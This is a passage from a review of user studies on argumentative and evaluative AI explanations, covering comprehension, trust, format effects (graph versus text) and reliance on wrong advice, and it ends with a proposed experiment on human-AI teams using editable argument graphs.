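Albini and colleagues tested DAX on 72 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, using its word clouds for the filters of the news classifier. When asked which topic fitted a word cloud, participants chose one that the filter strongly supported over 97 per cent of the time. They matched a cloud to the right phrase out of four in 65.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. They could classify over 80 per cent of the articles from the strongest supporter and strongest attacker alone, without seeing the text.

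This is good evidence that participants understood at least what the word clouds represent. Two further tasks measured agreement with human judgement. Participants linked a phrase to a topic it strongly supported in over 96 per cent of answers, and when choosing between two words, they picked the network's strongest supporter in 85 per cent. This agreement is reassuring about the network but is a poor test of an explanation. If a network had learned to recognise business news from an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation should conflict with human judgement.

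Participants also rated DAX against LIME or SHAP. They thought DAX gave more insight into the network than either, and found it more trustworthy than SHAP but not significantly more so than LIME. Albini and colleagues used only articles that the network had classified with more than 95 per cent confidence, so that a poor prediction would not make a good explanation look bad. This makes sense for testing comprehension, but the study therefore cannot show whether readers would have trusted a wrong prediction less.

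A 2021 study by Rago, Cocarascu, Toni and others has the same gap. It compared argumentative explanations of film recommendations presented as text, as a table and as a conversation. Rago and colleagues report that all three formats improved people's comprehension of the recommender and their trust in it. However, more trust is only an improvement if the recommender is trustworthy. People preferred different formats, which supports building one framework and presenting it in several ways.

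In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), 184 participants exchanged arguments with an AI assistant about whether a venue suited a company event. They rated their confidence in each argument, ranked four perspectives on the venue and reported how satisfied they were. The venue was fictional, so nobody could check whether participants who believed the assistant were right to.

### Format can matter more than content

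DAX, LIME and SHAP explanations differ in both content and format, so the ratings could reflect either. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, using QCancer, a tool that predicts cancer risk. Members of the public and medical students saw SHAP explanations as charts, and explanations from a simpler method, Occlusion-1, as charts or text.

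Participants said they understood and trusted the Occlusion-1 explanations more than the SHAP charts. But when the researchers took format into account, only the text version of Occlusion-1 did better. People seem to have preferred reading sentences, whichever method had produced the content. None of these explanations was an argument graph, but the result suggests that if a graph does better than a bar chart, the format may be responsible rather than the arguments.

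### The same reasons as a graph and as text

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative test of format in *Graphionale*. They first asked ten people to try out and redesign a simple graph of a language model's reasons. Several complained that the boxes held so much text that it was like reading the original again. One suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes each, or at most 20 boxes.

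The main study had 204 participants. Some solved verbal puzzles, such as working out when a person could have visited a park, and others solved visual puzzles about patterns of shapes. Each participant answered 15 questions, saw a language model's reasons for an answer and could then change their own. For five of the questions, the reasons defended a wrong answer. Half the groups saw the reasons as a graph of supports and objections, and the others saw the same reasons as organised text.

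The table shows how the graph groups differed from the text groups. The first three rows are in percentage points and the others are differences in average ratings.

| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong answer | −14.4 | no significant difference |
| Replaced a wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right answer | no significant difference | +18.6 |
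| Satisfaction | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Helpfulness | no significant difference | +0.68 |
| Mental demand | +0.53 | +0.94 |

People did better with the graph on verbal puzzles and worse with it on visual puzzles. In both cases, they preferred the format that helped them less, so choosing a format by satisfaction alone would have led to the wrong choice.

A plausible reason, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that each box in a verbal puzzle corresponds to a step of reasoning, so a reader can find the step that fails. In a visual puzzle, the reader has to check the boxes against a picture, and the graph doesn't help with that. People may also have overestimated their understanding, since they spent 28.2 seconds on each visual puzzle with the graph and 36.7 with the text.

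The benefit on verbal puzzles was modest and came from the hard questions. Four of the ten hard questions came with wrong answers, and readers of the graph followed these 19.9 points less often, or about 0.8 fewer wrong answers followed per person. Across all ten, the share of answers that people rightly accepted or rejected rose by 5.7 points, or about 0.6 of a question, which was not statistically significant. These figures imply that the graph also led people to reject slightly more right answers. The benefit was mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and others showed no reliable difference between the formats.

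The experiment mostly tested graphs as a way to display arguments. A language model drew each graph to justify an answer that the researchers had already chosen, and the researchers did not use an argumentation semantics to compute a verdict from it. Models that have to defend a wrong answer may also make more obvious mistakes than models that reach one by accident. Every group received reasons in some form, so the comparison does not show how much either format improves on giving no reasons.

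### Reasons for one answer or for all of them

Many explanations argue only for the system's own answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 320 people. The participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned above a threshold. They saw a language model's prediction either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

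No style of explanation significantly changed accuracy, but the explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. The more persuasive styles may also have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, though this comes from an exploratory analysis.

Miller has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, in which a system gives the evidence for and against each option and need not recommend one. Rago suggests that frameworks with attacks and supports would suit this well. Two experiments have tested evaluative AI without such frameworks, and their results conflict.

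Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge whether the price of a house was low, medium or high from six features. The program measured how strongly each feature x favoured an option h:

weight of evidence = log( P(x | h) / P(x | not h) )

One group saw the program's prediction of a house's price with the evidence for it. The other two groups did not see the prediction. One of them saw the same evidence as the first group, and the other saw the evidence for and against all three price categories. The weight of a piece of evidence was the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that Timmer and colleagues used to compare arguments from Bayesian networks. For example, if 60 per cent of expensive houses and 20 per cent of the others are well built, good construction has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high".

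The third group made the best decisions. Its members followed wrong predictions less often than people who saw the recommendation, but were slightly more likely to go against right ones. Their written comments about their choices also showed that they relied more on the evidence and less on their own background knowledge.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. Participants used 20 characteristics to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Their pay depended on the Brier score, the average squared error of their estimates. An estimate of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the person earns more than the median and 0.64 if not, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. One group received no help, and the other four received a recommendation, the evidence, both, or buttons that revealed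 the evidence for and against.

The group with buttons did not make significantly better decisions, and people engaged little with the evidence. Differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues used six features and showed evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz used 20 and showed evidence only when people asked for it. Four estimates per person also make a small benefit harder to detect. People cannot benefit from counterarguments they do not read, so designers should be wary of hiding them behind a button.

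### The comparisons that are missing

| Study | Reasons from a framework with a semantics? | Main outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Albini and colleagues (news topics) | Yes | Understanding, liking |
| Rago (films) | Yes | Comprehension, trust, preferences |
| Rago and colleagues (cancer risk) | No | Liking |
| Wang and colleagues (puzzles) | No | Liking, warranted trust, corrected answers |
| Marusich and colleagues (students, incomes) | No | Decisions, reliance on right and wrong advice |
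| Le and colleagues (house prices) | No | Decisions, warranted trust |
| Kornowicz (incomes) | No | Decisions, time, mental effort |

Two studies used a framework with a semantics and four others measured decisions, but no study did both, so the evidence that argument graphs improve decisions is indirect.

None of these studies compares an intrinsic explanation with a post-hoc one for the same decision, although the case for intrinsic models rests on the difference between them. Such a test would be easy to set up with AA-CBR. One group could read the dispute tree that produced a decision, and another could read a debate about the same decision built by Prakken and Ratsma's post-hoc method, which also cites past cases. Researchers could present both in the same layout, then change one feature of the case and ask readers to predict the new decision. If the intrinsic group predicted no better,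 the extra faithfulness of its explanation would be of little use to those readers, though it might still help an auditor.

### Judging people and system together

Because Vasileiou and colleagues want people and AI systems to share one editable graph, they propose to evaluate the two as a team. Current benchmarks test separate skills, such as how accurately a program extracts arguments from text. A system could do well on all of them and still be a hindrance at work. They ask four questions:

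- Does the system save time, or does inspecting and correcting arguments take longer than working alone?
- Do joint decisions contain fewer errors, and have sounder justifications, than those of the person or the AI alone?
- How easily can people find and correct mistakes, and do the corrections carry through the chain of reasoning?
- Does the system reduce mental effort or increase it?

Vasileiou and colleagues expect the AI to assemble more evidence than a person could, and the person to contribute values and knowledge of the situation. For instance, a physician might know that a patient's genetic profile makes a drug interaction less dangerous. They also worry that people will rely on the AI too much or doubt it needlessly. They want systems to show which arguments rest on strong evidence, which are speculative, and which conclusions would change if a premise changed.

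Freedman and colleagues' proofs of contestability already cover the direction in which an edit can move an ArgLLM's verdict, so that part of the question about corrections needs no human participants. The proofs do not cover whether a person will pick the right argument to change. *Graphionale* does not settle this either, because its readers could expand and collapse the graph but not edit it. *Graphionale* proposes editable graphs as a next step.

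### An experiment on time and errors

A suitable task would be checking health claims with known answers, each with ten passages of evidence. The participants should be people who do this kind of work, such as fact-checkers. Researchers would assign them at random to four groups, all of which could read the passages:

| Group | Help from the system |
|---|---|
| Unaided | None |
| Text | A verdict and the arguments in prose |
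| Fixed graph | The same verdict and arguments as a graph with scores |
| Editable graph | The same graph, which recalculates the verdict after each change |

Comparing the text with the fixed graph would isolate the effect of format, and comparing the fixed graph with the editable one would isolate the effect of editing. The researchers would also run the system alone on the same claims. The timer should start when a claim appears and stop at the final decision, so that the recorded time includes all the reading and editing.

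The experiment should use mistakes the system makes naturally. Beforehand, experts would record the cause of each, such as a false argument, a bad score, a wrong relation or a missing argument. Researchers could then use the log of edits to check whether people repaired the actual fault, changed something else and reached the right verdict by luck, or made a correct verdict wrong. They should analyse missing arguments separately, because nothing in the graph shows that they are missing. Participants could also fill in the NASA-TLX questionnaire on mental effort, as Kornowicz's participants did.

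The training can borrow from *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment in which people could request an AI's arguments for each of two answers. Participants were told that a flaw in the argument for one answer does not prove the other answer correct, and were then asked a question to check that they understood this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) required participants to write at least 50 characters of feedback in every round. This requirement would make people engage with the arguments but would also take time, so it should be tested in a separate group.

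Suppose that unaided people made 30 errors per 100 claims and took five minutes per claim. The system alone made 25 errors, and people with the editable graph made 20 but took six minutes per claim. Compared with working unaided, using the graph would take 100 more minutes and prevent ten errors, or ten minutes per error prevented. Compared with accepting the system's verdicts, it would take 600 more minutes and prevent five errors, or two hours per error prevented. That much time might be justified for a drug warning but not for a film review.

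The experiment would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 30 to 20 per cent, and about 1,100 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 25 to 20 per cent. In practice it would need more, because decisions by the same person, or about the same claim, tend to be similar.
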